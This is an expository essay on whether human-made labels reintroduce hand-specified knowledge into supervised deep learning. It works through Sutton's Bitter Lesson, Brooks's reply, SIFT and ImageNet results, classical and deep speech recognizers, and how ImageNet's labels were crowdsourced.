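# Human Labeling as Hand-Specification in Supervised Deep Learning

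## The claim that general methods need no built-in knowledge, and the objection from labels

Supervised learning is a way of building software from examples instead of rules. People collect inputs, such as photographs or recordings, and give each one a label, which is the answer they want. A computer then adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. Many of the best-known successes of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, came from supervised learning, including networks that name the objects in a photograph or turn speech into text. Before these networks, researchers designed by hand the quantities that a program should compute from an image or a sound.

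The computer scientist Richard Sutton, in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), took these systems as evidence for the much broader claim that general methods that exploit computation beat methods with human knowledge built in. By a general method, he meant a learning or search procedure that nobody designed around one task. People still read the history his way. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* presents the lesson as supported by recent history, then discusses its implications for economics. One objection, the labeling argument, is that the human knowledge is still there because people put it into the labels. Following this argument requires knowing what a label does during training.

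### One image, one label, one correction

In *Deep Learning*, a Georgia Tech lecture course, Xu follows a photograph of a cat, which a person has labeled "cat", through a classifier that can give three answers. The classifier computes a score for each answer from the pixels. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three.

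| Class | Score | *e* to the score | Probability | Target set by the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 | 1 |
| car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0 |

The classifier's best guess is "car". The loss measures how far this output is from the label, and a common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the labeled class. For the label "cat", that is −ln(0.13), or about 2.04. The loss would be zero if the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Three equal probabilities would give a loss of about 1.1, so this output is worse than a blind guess. The calculation uses only the label and the output, so if the person had written "car", the same output would have had a loss of only 0.14.

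The training program then corrects the classifier's adjustable numbers, called weights. For each weight, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Xu shows the slow way of doing this on a separate example with a loss of 1.25347. Adding 0.0001 to one weight lowers the loss to 1.25322, a slope of −2.5, so that weight should go up. Adding the same amount to another weight raises the loss to 1.25353, a slope of 0.6, so that weight should go down. In practice, a procedure called backpropagation computes all the slopes together by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers. Suppose one correction on the cat photograph raises the cat score to 4.1 and lowers the car score to 4.2. The probability of "cat" then rises to 0.47 and the loss falls to about 0.75.

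Training repeats this over many examples. If *x* stands for an image, *y* for its label, θ for the weights and *N* for the number of examples, the quantity to reduce is the average

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ −ln p_θ(y_i | x_i).

One setting of the weights counts as better than another if it gives a lower L. A typical system has hundreds of millions of weights and is trained on hundreds of millions of labeled examples, according to a review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). After training, researchers measure the network's performance on a test set of examples that were not used in training. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of test examples for which the network's top answer matches the label. Labels are therefore used both to adjust the weights during training and to evaluate the finished network.

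LeCun and colleagues predicted many more successes for deep learning because it needs "very little engineering by hand". They meant that engineers no longer had to design features, the intermediate quantities (edges, then motifs, then parts of objects) that a network learns for itself. Their account of supervised learning, on the same page, starts with people collecting a large set of images and labeling each with its category. They did not count this work as engineering by hand, and the labeling argument is largely about whether they should have.

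### Sutton's essay of March 2019

Sutton's essay, published on 13 March 2019, argues from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A research project is usually too brief to benefit much from the fall, so researchers who want quick improvements build in what they know about the domain. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks that in practice they compete for researchers' time, and that built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it worse at using computation.

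Sutton bases the bitter lesson on four historical observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run, it plateaus and even inhibits further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Some twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defense research agency, entrants that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes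 and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods based on hidden Markov models. Sutton writes that deep learning continued this trend, using less human knowledge, more computation and "learning on huge training sets". Vision researchers had looked for edges, for generalized cylinders (simple solid shapes that a program might combine into an object) or for SIFT features, which describe small patches of an image by a fixed formula. Sutton writes that the field has discarded all of this, and that modern networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small filter at every position in the image.

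Sutton does not discuss one difference between these cases. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, so a program can play itself and learn the result. No comparable rule determines whether a photograph shows a Samoyed or a white wolf, an example from LeCun and colleagues, so a person has to decide. Sutton mentions the huge training sets used for speech but not who transcribed the recordings. He mentions no training data for vision, and the word "label" does not appear in the essay. As a list of what people put into a vision network, his "only" therefore covers the network's design but omits the answers people supplied to train it.

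Sutton ends his essay by arguing that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, which belong to an endlessly complex outside world. He says people should build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", so that the resulting systems can discover things as people do rather than merely contain what people have discovered. Labels complicate this advice. A network that recognizes cats has captured something complex, but it relied on a great many human decisions about which pictures show a cat. The essay does not settle whether such a network has discovered what a cat looks like or received that knowledge from people.

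### Brooks's reply

Six days later, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave six reasons why he thought Sutton was wrong. The second appears to be the earliest clear statement of the labeling argument.

Brooks's objection begins with color constancy, people's ability to see an object as having roughly the same color under different lighting. The convolutional networks of 2019 did not have this ability built in. Brooks connects this to a well-known case in which a network trained for autonomous driving classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He writes that a person would not make that mistake, since people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The relation between a pixel's color and the object's color is complicated, and tens of millions of training images were too few to teach it. Brooks argues that bigger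 and better training sets, which a defender of learning might propose as the solution, would only move the human work into making the sets and "encoding what we want the system to learn in the labels". He calls this move a sleight of hand, because it is "just as much building knowledge in" as designing a color constancy stage directly.

Brooks was discussing training sets that did not yet exist, as a proposed cure for a failure. The labeling argument applies his thought to the training sets behind the successes that Sutton cites. But Brooks's "just as much" is a claim about quantity, while the labeling argument is only that hand-specification moved, not that its amount stayed the same. The amount in the labels can be roughly measured. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, notes that a label for one of *N* categories conveys on average at most log₂(*N*)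 bits of information. With a thousand categories that is just under ten bits, so a million labels hold at most about ten million bits, or 1.2 megabytes. Brooks gives no figure for a color constancy stage to compare with this.

Brooks's other points are separate from his objection about labels, though readers have run them together. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, a response published four days after Brooks's, summed up his position as being about the human "design and architecture choices" that made the successes work, which fairly describes two of his six reasons. Brooks observes that engineers design the front end of a convolutional network so that it can recognize an object anywhere in the frame, and that for most problems a person still has to find a suitable network and training regime. Sutton had already conceded some of this by mentioning convolution. The question of architecture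 is independent of labels, because a network that learned without labels would still have an architecture, and a program that searched for its own architecture would still need a way to score the results.

The rest of Brooks's case is mostly about the data, computation and power that learning systems need. Data sets can run to billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and only very large companies can pay for the computation. He reports that some computer architects see the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. A self-driving car needs about 2,500 watts for its computing, while a human brain needs 20, and chips designed to save power tie the hardware to one network structure. These are objections to Sutton's reliance on ever cheaper computation, and their strength doesn't depend on whether people label images. Brooks counts all of these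 needs, along with human ingenuity, in the total cost of a solution, whereas the labeling argument concerns only one part of that total.

The idea that labeling resembles programming is older than Brooks's reply. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0*, from November 2017, described the data set and the network's architecture as the source code of a new kind of software, which training compiles into a working program. In his account, the people who label data are the new programmers, and when a network fails on a rare case, they add labeled examples of that case instead of writing code. Karpathy welcomed this change, writing that for many real problems, collecting the data is much easier than writing the program. He was not arguing against general methods, but Brooks later based an objection on a similar observation.

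### The argument in four premises

Two terms make the argument easier to state. Hand-specification means people stating, by rule or by example, what a system should compute for a particular task. A hand-built feature is a quantity that a program computes from an image or sound by a formula that a researcher designed. The argument then runs:

1. The deep learning systems that succeeded at image and speech recognition replaced hand-built features with large human-labeled datasets.
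2. The labels were the standard by which every candidate network was scored.
3. Supplying that standard case by case is a way of specifying the task by hand.
4. The successes needed it.

Conclusion: hand-specification moved from the solution (the program that does the recognizing) into the evaluation (the procedure that scores it), and did not disappear.

Premise 1 is a historical claim. It would be false if the winning systems had kept their hand-built features, or if most of their labels had come from something other than human judgment. The word "replaced" can also be challenged. LeCun and colleagues describe the older design as a hand-built feature extractor followed by a trainable classifier, and such classifiers commonly learn from labels too. If the older systems used the same kind and number of labels, then labels did not replace the features, and hand-specification shrank, whereas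 the conclusion says it moved. The number of labels therefore matters. Bengio and colleagues credit the breakthrough at the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which systems had to recognize a thousand classes of object, to more than a million labeled images and the efficient use of graphics processors.

Anything besides labels that decided which network was better would count against premise 2. One candidate is the preliminary stage used to train the speech networks that set records from 2009, in which each layer learned to reconstruct its own input without labels. Other candidates are the term that many training procedures add to the loss to penalize complicated models whatever the labels are, and engineers' concern for speed and memory. The premise can still hold despite these as long as the labels determine which answers are right. Cases in which a network was right and its label wrong would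 be more damaging, because anyone who recognized them must have been using another standard.

Premise 3 is about what counts as specifying, so no experiment can settle it. Sutton's own vocabulary gives it some support, since *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a standard textbook, defines the label as a "specification" of the correct action for the situation in the example. But specifying the answer to one case may be different from specifying a task. Someone can write "cat" under a photograph without knowing how she recognized the cat, and the network has to handle photographs that nobody labeled. A critic could also object that the notion of hand-specification is too broad. If it covers every statement of what people want from a system, then it covers the rules of chess, and the premise no longer distinguishes Sutton's favorite examples from the ones it was meant to count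 against.

Premise 4 is a claim about what would have happened without human labels, so the relevant evidence comes from removing them. Researchers can train on targets computed from the raw data itself (self-supervised learning), or on by-products of other activity such as captions and hashtags (weak supervision), and compare the accuracy. They can also use fewer labels, or scramble them, and measure how far performance falls. But the premise is about the past, so a recent network that does well without labels would not prove that researchers in 2012 could have managed without them, given the data and computers they had. Researchers may also still use labels at a later stage. In some of the self-supervised work that Bengio and colleagues describe, the network learns features from unlabeled images, and researchers then use labels to train a small classifier on those features.

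## Hand-built features and what replaced them

Premise 1 contains two historical claims, that deep learning removed hand-built features and that human-labeled datasets took their place. The first is easy to examine because deep learning systems and systems with hand-built features competed on the same benchmarks for a few years. Those results are also relevant to the second claim, because the older systems learned from labels too.

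### How SIFT describes a patch of an image

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) was one of the vision methods that Sutton said the field had discarded. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes the full method. SIFT turns a small patch of an image into a descriptor, a list of 128 numbers that should stay nearly the same when the object is closer, rotated or under different light.

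The program first decides which patches to describe. It blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each version from the next, which brings out spots of different sizes. A point becomes a candidate if its value is higher than those of all 26 neighbors, or lower than all of them. Eight of these neighbors are in the same difference image, and nine are in each of the two adjacent ones. The program discards candidates with little contrast, and also those on edges, whose position along the edge is hard to fix. A photograph of 500 by 500 pixels typically leaves about 2,000 points, called keypoints. Around each one, the program does the following:

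1. It measures how strongly brightness changes at each nearby pixel, and in which direction. It sorts the directions into 36 bins and takes the strongest as the orientation of the patch. Later measurements are relative to this orientation, so rotating the photograph has little effect.
2. It takes a 16-by-16 grid of samples, at a scale that matches the size of the spot, and divides the grid into 16 square cells.
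3. Within each cell, it adds up the strength of the brightness changes in each of eight directions. Sixteen cells with eight totals each give the 128 numbers. An edge can move a little within its cell without altering the totals much.
4. It scales the 128 numbers so that their squares add up to 1, reduces any number above 0.2 to 0.2, and scales the list again.

The last step reduces the effect of lighting. Brightening the whole image by a constant amount doesn't change the differences between pixels. Doubling the contrast doubles every total, but the scaling cancels this. Uneven lighting can make a few totals very large, and the cap limits their effect.

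People's knowledge and experiments went into every part of the descriptor. Lowe chose the cap of 0.2 by testing images of the same objects under different lighting, and he chose sixteen cells with eight directions because larger descriptors were more sensitive to distortion. The idea of letting edges shift came from a model of cells in the visual cortex. Lowe did not need labels for most of this tuning because he rotated and rescaled 32 photographs by computer and added noise to them, so he could calculate where each keypoint should reappear.

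SIFT also needed few examples to recognize a particular object. The program stored descriptors from reference photographs and looked for at least three matching keypoints that implied the same position for the object. Lowe recommended a reference view at least every 30 degrees, or about a dozen photographs for a full turn. Hand-built features do save labels in cases like this. But a program that can find one toy from a dozen photographs cannot necessarily tell dogs from cats, and the ImageNet competition tested how well programs recognized categories.

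### ImageNet before and after 2012

To recognize a category, researchers typically computed descriptors at many points in a photograph and matched each one to the nearest entry in a codebook of typical descriptors. With a codebook of 1,000 entries, the photograph became a list of 1,000 counts, one for each entry. A method called a spatial pyramid kept some information about layout by counting separately in different parts of the image. A classifier, usually a support vector machine, then learned from labeled photographs how much weight to give each count when scoring each category.

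*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account of the competition, describes several variations on this design. The 2010 winner, from NEC, combined SIFT with a second hand-built descriptor. The 2011 winner, from Xerox, used Fisher vectors, which record how often each type of descriptor occurs and how the descriptors differ from typical ones.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet. Its input was the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Its five convolutional and three fully connected layers, with 60 million weights in all, learned both the features and the classification. The team trained it on graphics processors and used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them.

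The competition counted an answer as correct if the image's label was among a system's five best guesses. AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4 percent. The best entry with hand-built features, a University of Tokyo system that used Fisher vectors, had 26.2 percent. AlexNet's better-known figure of 15.3 percent is for entries that also trained on extra ImageNet data, so it can't be compared with the Tokyo result on equal labels.

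*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, points out that every group trained on the same set of about 1.2 million images and faced the same test set. The labels therefore cannot explain the gap of almost ten percentage points. AlexNet did better because it learned its features and had enough computation to do so, as Sutton would predict. Hand-built features also seem to have been reaching a limit. Their best error rates were 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.8 percent in 2011 and 26.2 percent in 2012, though three years of one competition are a short record. Most entrants switched to deep convolutional networks in 2013, and the winning error rate fell to 6.7 percent in 2014 and 2.25 percent in 2017.

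ImageNet's labels gave every entrant a far larger training set than before, and a defender of the labeling argument can reply that the labels had already made their contribution in this way. Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng, who built ImageNet with colleagues, described it similarly in *Where have we been?*, a set of slides from the competition's last year. They wrote that they wanted to shift the field's focus from modeling to data, and they compared ImageNet's 15 million images with 9,000 in Caltech 101 and 30,000 in PASCAL VOC, two earlier datasets. It is plausible that progress depended on the labels coming first and that the hand-built features went later, but every system had those labels. Their contribution does not show that they did the job SIFT used to do, because the SIFT systems had the same labels and still needed SIFT.

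### The classical speech recognizer

Speech recognizers before deep learning contained more hand-built parts than vision systems. The usual input was a list of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. To compute them, a program cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the power at each frequency. It adds up the power in bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The bands follow the mel scale, an approximation of how people hear pitch, for which a common formula is

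m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700),

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. The first 1,000 hertz cover 1,000 mels, but the next 1,000 cover only about 520. The program then takes the logarithm of each band's power and applies a cosine transform, which describes the spectrum as a sum of smooth waves. It keeps roughly the first 13 coefficients. These capture the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue and lips, and leave out most of the fine detail. Engineers usually added the changes in these numbers from frame to frame.

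The next parts of the recognizer connected these numbers to words. Linguists and engineers drew up a set of phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and a pronunciation dictionary that spelled each word in phonemes. A hidden Markov model represented each phoneme as a chain of states, usually three, for its beginning, middle and end. "Cat" has three phonemes, so it would have nine states. At each frame, the model either stayed in the same state or moved to the next, with a probability for each.

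For each state *s*, a Gaussian mixture model gave the probability of the numbers in a frame *x* as a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, P(x | s) = Σ w_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k). Because neighboring sounds affect each other, the better recognizers had separate states for each phoneme in different contexts, known as triphones. A language model gave the probability of each word sequence, and the recognizer searched for the words *W* that maximized P(W) × P(sound | W). People wrote the dictionary and the MFCC formula, but the mixture models learned from transcribed recordings, so this system also depended on labels.

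### Deep networks on the same recordings

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, reported the groups' first results with deep networks. The networks replaced only the mixture models, and the states of the hidden Markov model and the language model stayed. A network took in several neighboring frames and gave a probability for each state. The older recognizer supplied the frame-by-frame training targets by aligning each transcript with its recording.

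The usual measure in speech is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The review gives these results, all in percent:

| Task | Hours of training speech | Deep network | Mixture model, same data | Mixture model, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 309 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
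| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5 | 18.8 | – |
| Bing voice search (sentence errors) | 24 | 30.4 | 36.2 | – |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6 | 52.3 | – |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3 | – | 16.0 (far more than 5,870 hours) |

The Switchboard experiments, which used the same recordings and transcripts throughout, also show where the improvement came from. A network with one hidden layer, given a single frame, had an error rate of 29.4 percent, which was worse than the mixture model. Adding neighboring frames reduced this to 25.7 percent. Using seven layers, with the same total of about 45 million weights, reduced it to 19.6 percent. Aligning the transcripts better with the recordings then reduced the error rate by another percentage point, so better targets helped, but much less than depth.

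These networks still used hand-built features. Some used MFCCs, and the broadcast news network used features that engineers had carefully adapted to each speaker. On TIMIT, a small benchmark of read sentences, the best network's phoneme error rate fell from 22.4 to 20.7 percent when Hinton and colleagues left out the cosine transform, a step in the MFCC formula, and gave the network the energy in the mel bands directly. The transform had been useful because it made the numbers roughly independent, which helped the older mixture models but was unnecessary for deep networks.

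### Did the older methods gain less from more labels?

The labeling argument would be stronger if hand-built features had made large datasets unnecessary, or if older systems had been unable to use such datasets. In either case, learned features might have won only because people kept adding labels. The speech results are some evidence that older systems used labels less efficiently, but they do not show that those systems had stopped improving.

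On Switchboard, the mixture model needed about six and a half times as much transcribed speech to match the deep network. The extra transcripts explain only part of the drop in its error rate from 27.4 to 18.6 percent, because the larger system also adapted to each speaker and combined several passes over the recording. Google's mixture model made more errors than Google's deep network, despite being trained on more data. Deep networks therefore needed fewer labels than the systems they replaced to reach a given accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that labels took over the role of hand-built features.

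On broadcast news, however, the advantage of learned features shrank as the amount of training speech grew. IBM researchers compared a standard recognizer with one whose mixture models received features from a deep network. When training speech increased from 50 to 430 hours, the standard recognizer's error rate fell 2.8 points, from 18.8 to 16.0 percent, while the newer system's fell 2.0 points, from 17.5 to 15.5 percent. This is only one comparison, and the newer system was a hybrid that kept the mixture models, but it counts against any general claim that hand-built features could not benefit from more labels.

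More labels made the deep networks more accurate. In the Bing experiments, doubling the transcribed speech from 24 to 48 hours raised sentence accuracy from 69.6 to 71.7 percent. When researchers used the extra recordings only for preliminary training without transcripts, accuracy rose to just 69.8 percent. But labels do not explain why the networks beat mixture models trained on equal amounts of data.

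### Deep Speech 2

Three years later, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu removed much more of the classical recognizer. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes a single network that takes in a spectrogram, a record of the power at each frequency over time, and produces letters without using phonemes or a pronunciation dictionary. The best English version has about 100 million weights in three convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers that carry information forward and backward along the recording, and one fully connected layer.

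A transcript does not show when each letter occurs, so the loss must allow for different timings. At each time step, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a blank. Connectionist temporal classification adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the transcript after merging adjacent repeated letters and then removing blanks. For a recording with two time steps and the transcript "a", the sequences "a, a", "a, blank" and "blank, a" all reduce to the transcript. If the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 at each step, the total is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84, and the loss is −ln(0.84), or about 0.17. Training can therefore use ordinary transcripts without an older recognizer to align them frame by frame.

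The same design worked for Mandarin. The team changed the output to about 6,000 characters and did not need to model the language's tones explicitly. For a classical recognizer, a new language would have meant a new pronunciation model. Amodei and colleagues also compared their English system with its predecessor and with paid workers who transcribed the test recordings. The word error rates, in percent, included these:

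| Test recordings | Deep Speech 1 | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud (1992 test set) | 4.94 | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| Audiobooks, clean recordings | 7.89 | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Indian-accented English | 45.35 | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Speech in real background noise | 67.94 | 21.79 | 11.84 |

The labeled data also changed in this comparison, unlike in the 2012 ones. Deep Speech 1 had trained on over 7,000 hours of labeled speech, while the new English system trained on 11,940, nearly forty times the Switchboard training set. When the team trained one network on different amounts of this speech, its error rate fell from 29.2 percent with 120 hours to 13.8 percent with 1,200 and 8.5 percent with 12,000. A network that has to learn spelling and pronunciation from transcripts apparently needs a lot of them. This is the best evidence in the speech record for the labeling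 argument, because people stopped writing down pronunciations and supplied many more transcripts. But the team did not train a recognizer with a pronunciation dictionary on the same recordings, so the experiment does not show how many hours of transcripts a dictionary would have saved.

Deep Speech 2 relies on unlabeled text as well as transcripts. Its separate language model was trained on 250 million lines of unlabeled English, and it reduced the error rate of one nine-layer version of the network from 14.9 to 9.5 percent.

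### What people still chose

In *Rethinking supervised learning*, Hernandez-Garcia (2020) wrote that LeCun and colleagues had overstated their claim about avoiding hand engineering, because people still designed network architectures by hand and labeled data. ImageNet results after 2012 support his point about architecture. Errors fell steadily, and the winners in 2014, 2015 and 2017 all used new architectures designed by human engineers, so more computation alone does not explain their results.

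Convolution is the clearest example of knowledge that stayed in the design. It builds in the assumption that an edge in one corner of an image is the same kind of thing as an edge in another. Without that assumption, a network would have to learn the two separately. In Deep Speech 2, Amodei and colleagues measured how much such an assumption can help by comparing two networks, each with three convolutional layers and about 35 million weights. One applied its filters at different times, and the other at different times and frequencies. The second design suits speech because different speakers produce similar sounds at somewhat different frequencies. With the same labels, the second design reduced errors from 20.2 to 14.7 percent on noisy recordings and from 9.2 to 8.6 percent on ordinary ones.

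The spectrogram is also a hand-built feature under the definition used in the labeling argument, though it is much less specific than MFCCs. Deep Speech 2 learns from spectrograms, which a fixed formula produces by separating the sound wave into frequencies. Some later speech networks take the sound wave as input and learn this stage too.

Researchers also put knowledge into the training examples through augmentation, which means altering an example while keeping its label. AlexNet's designers trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of photographs, and the Baidu team added noise to 40 percent of its recordings. Augmentation lets one human label cover many examples, but someone has to know which alterations keep the label correct for a given task. Mirroring is safe for photographs of cats but not for letters, because a mirrored "b" looks like a "d".

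Later architectures removed some of these assumptions. The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, divides an image into square patches and learns which patches to combine, with much less built-in knowledge of their layout than a convolutional network has. In the original experiments, it did worse than convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better after training on about 300 million images from a private Google collection. In this case, removing knowledge from the architecture increased the demand for labeled data, as the labeling argument would suggest, although software had assigned the labels in Google's collection. Researchers at Facebook soon obtained competitive results from ImageNet alone, using heavier augmentation and, in their best version, also training the transformer to imitate a convolutional network.

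## How the labels for ImageNet and speech recognition were made

ImageNet's labels came from people, unlike those in Google's collection. Whether human labels replaced hand-built features depends on what people contributed, which varied a lot. ImageNet's workers answered yes-or-no questions about pictures that search engines had found. Court reporters transcribed some of the speech recordings word for word, while other recordings came with a text written beforehand.

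### Categories from WordNet

ImageNet's builders say on its website that they created it because vision researchers needed a common test of object recognition, with clear measures of success, and more training data. Both the test and the training data required a list of possible labels before anyone could label a photograph.

Fei-Fei Li took her list of categories from WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller had started at Princeton. According to Princeton Engineering, Li learned about it from Christiane Fellbaum, who by 2007 had spent 20 years helping to build it and whose team had entered more than 145,000 words. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into a synset, short for "synonym set". "Bank" belongs to one synset as the side of a river and to another as a financial institution. Each synset has a short definition and links to broader and narrower synsets.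 For example, "husky" links to "working dog", which links to "dog", and so on up to "mammal".

In *ImageNet*, the dataset's founding paper, Deng, Dong and colleagues aimed to illustrate most of WordNet's 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. The first version, in 2009, had 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets. By August 2014 the dataset had 14.2 million images in 21,841 synsets.

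WordNet made ImageNet's labels more specific than people would have made them unprompted. In an earlier project, the ESP game, two players saw the same image and had limited time to type matching words. The time pressure led them to type "bird" and rarely "sparrow", so most of the game's labels were everyday words. ImageNet had 147 categories of dog because WordNet's editors had listed them. Some synsets, such as "two-year-old horse", were useless for photographs, and about a fifth of the synsets in the first version had very few images.

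WordNet also contains knowledge about how categories relate to each other, which is close to the kind of knowledge that Sutton advises researchers not to build in. To use this knowledge, Deng and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each synset, then scored an image for "dog" by taking the highest score among "dog" and all the breeds below it. This beat the plain "dog" classifier, and the same method worked at nearly every level of the hierarchy. But Li and Deng observed in 2017 that relatively few researchers had ever used the hierarchy. Most used only the flat list of categories and the judgments about which pictures belonged to each, and so dropped much of the knowledge that WordNet's editors had written down.

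### Search results and votes

To find pictures for a synset, the team searched for its synonyms on several search engines (Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, according to a 2009 ImageNet poster). Because search engines return at most a thousand or so results per query, the team added more queries. For "whippet", which WordNet defines as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", the team also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". It then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, the team had an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per synset. Only about 10 percent of image search results were correct at the time.

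Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then checked the images. Each worker saw the synset's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and marked every image that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Workers didn't have to name the object themselves, so someone who had never heard of a Burmese cat could do the task by comparing the images with the definition.

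Workers often disagreed. When six of them looked at three pictures for "Burmese cat", they split three to three on the first and four to two on the second, and only the third picture got six yes votes. The team therefore collected several votes per image, and let the number depend on the category. For each synset, at least ten workers first voted on a random sample of images. From these votes, the team estimated how likely an image was to be a good example after any given combination of votes. Deng and colleagues give these estimates for two synsets:

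| Votes so far | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |

For the remaining images, workers kept voting until the confidence reached a preset threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95. A picture of a cat with one yes vote has a confidence of 0.85, so a second worker looks at it. If that worker also votes yes, the confidence rises to 0.97 and the picture goes into the dataset. If the second worker votes no, the confidence drops to 0.46, and a yes from a third worker only brings it back to 0.85. For "Burmese cat", two yes votes and no votes against give 0.83, and three give 0.90, so the picture needs more votes.

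The estimates come from images that at least ten people had judged, so "good" presumably means that a clear majority of the larger group accepted the image. In that case, an ImageNet label is a prediction of what a crowd of workers would say about a picture. No cat expert took part. On the poster, the team also measured disagreement directly, with the formula

d = −(f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)),

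where *f* is the share of yes votes. If all ten workers agree, *d* is 0. If eight vote yes and two vote no, it is 0.72, and an even split gives the maximum of 1. Workers tended to agree most about everyday categories, the ones people use when nobody asks them to be more specific.

An independent group checked the images in 80 synsets from the mammal and vehicle parts of the hierarchy and found that, on average, 99.7 percent were correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the competition's organizers later checked 1,500 of its test images and found five errors, so 99.7 percent of those were also correct. In the first check, people judged whether the named object was in the picture, much as the original workers had. A picture can pass this test and still show something else on the list just as clearly, and later researchers found more problems with the labels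 than one would expect from these figures.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the workers' checking improved recognition. Their simplest program shrank each image to 32 by 32 pixels, found the 100 stored images most similar to a test photograph, and counted how many belonged to the right category. It did better with the checked images than with the raw search results. A second program, which compared SIFT descriptors from full-size images, did much better than the first, even when it had only 100 images per category and the first had all of them. Part of its advantage came from the sharper images, so the test didn't separate the effect of better features from other differences. The human checking and the hand-built features both helped, and at that time a program with good features could make up for having far fewer labeled images.

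### Nineteen years of work

Li and Deng describe three attempts to get the images checked. The first relied on students, and the team's estimate of the time needed shows why it failed. It assumed 40,000 synsets with 10,000 candidate images each, three people per image, and a speed of two images per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds.

That is 19 years for one person working around the clock, or about 83 years of full-time work. Dividing the work among hundreds of people would make it feasible, and between 2007 and 2010 about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part through Mechanical Turk.

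The competition required much less of this labor. Its 2012 training set had 1.28 million images. If one candidate in ten was correct, workers had to look at about 13 million candidates. Three votes on each, at two images per second, would take about 5,300 hours, or less than three years of full-time work. The true figure was probably higher because few people can keep up that speed for long, though many of the pictures were obviously wrong.

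The second attempt used software to reduce the work. Li had already helped write a 2007 paper on a program that gathered pictures from the web automatically and improved its model of each category as it went, and she and Deng had worked on a 2008 method in which people labeled only some of the images and a program handled the rest. According to the newsletter Turing Post, the ImageNet team tried vision algorithms for a few months before deciding that this wasn't sustainable. Li and Deng say they thought machine-made datasets "can only match the best algorithms of the time", while datasets made by people could go beyond what those algorithms could do.

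If a program from 2008 that recognized Burmese cats only from the side had selected the training pictures, it would have thrown out those taken from the front, and a network trained on the rest would rarely have seen a Burmese cat from that angle. Using the program to label the test set would have done more damage, because the program would have gotten a perfect score by definition and a better network would have lost points wherever it disagreed. Test labels have to come from a source more reliable than the systems being compared, and in 2009 the only such source for photographs was people.

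The reasoning is less convincing for training data. The Deep Speech 2 paper, by Amodei and colleagues at Baidu, cites a project in which a large, slow speech recognizer transcribed tens of thousands of hours of recordings. The researchers filtered the transcripts and used them to retrain the recognizer, which became significantly more accurate. Under Li and Deng's principle, a recognizer could not improve by training on labels it had made itself.

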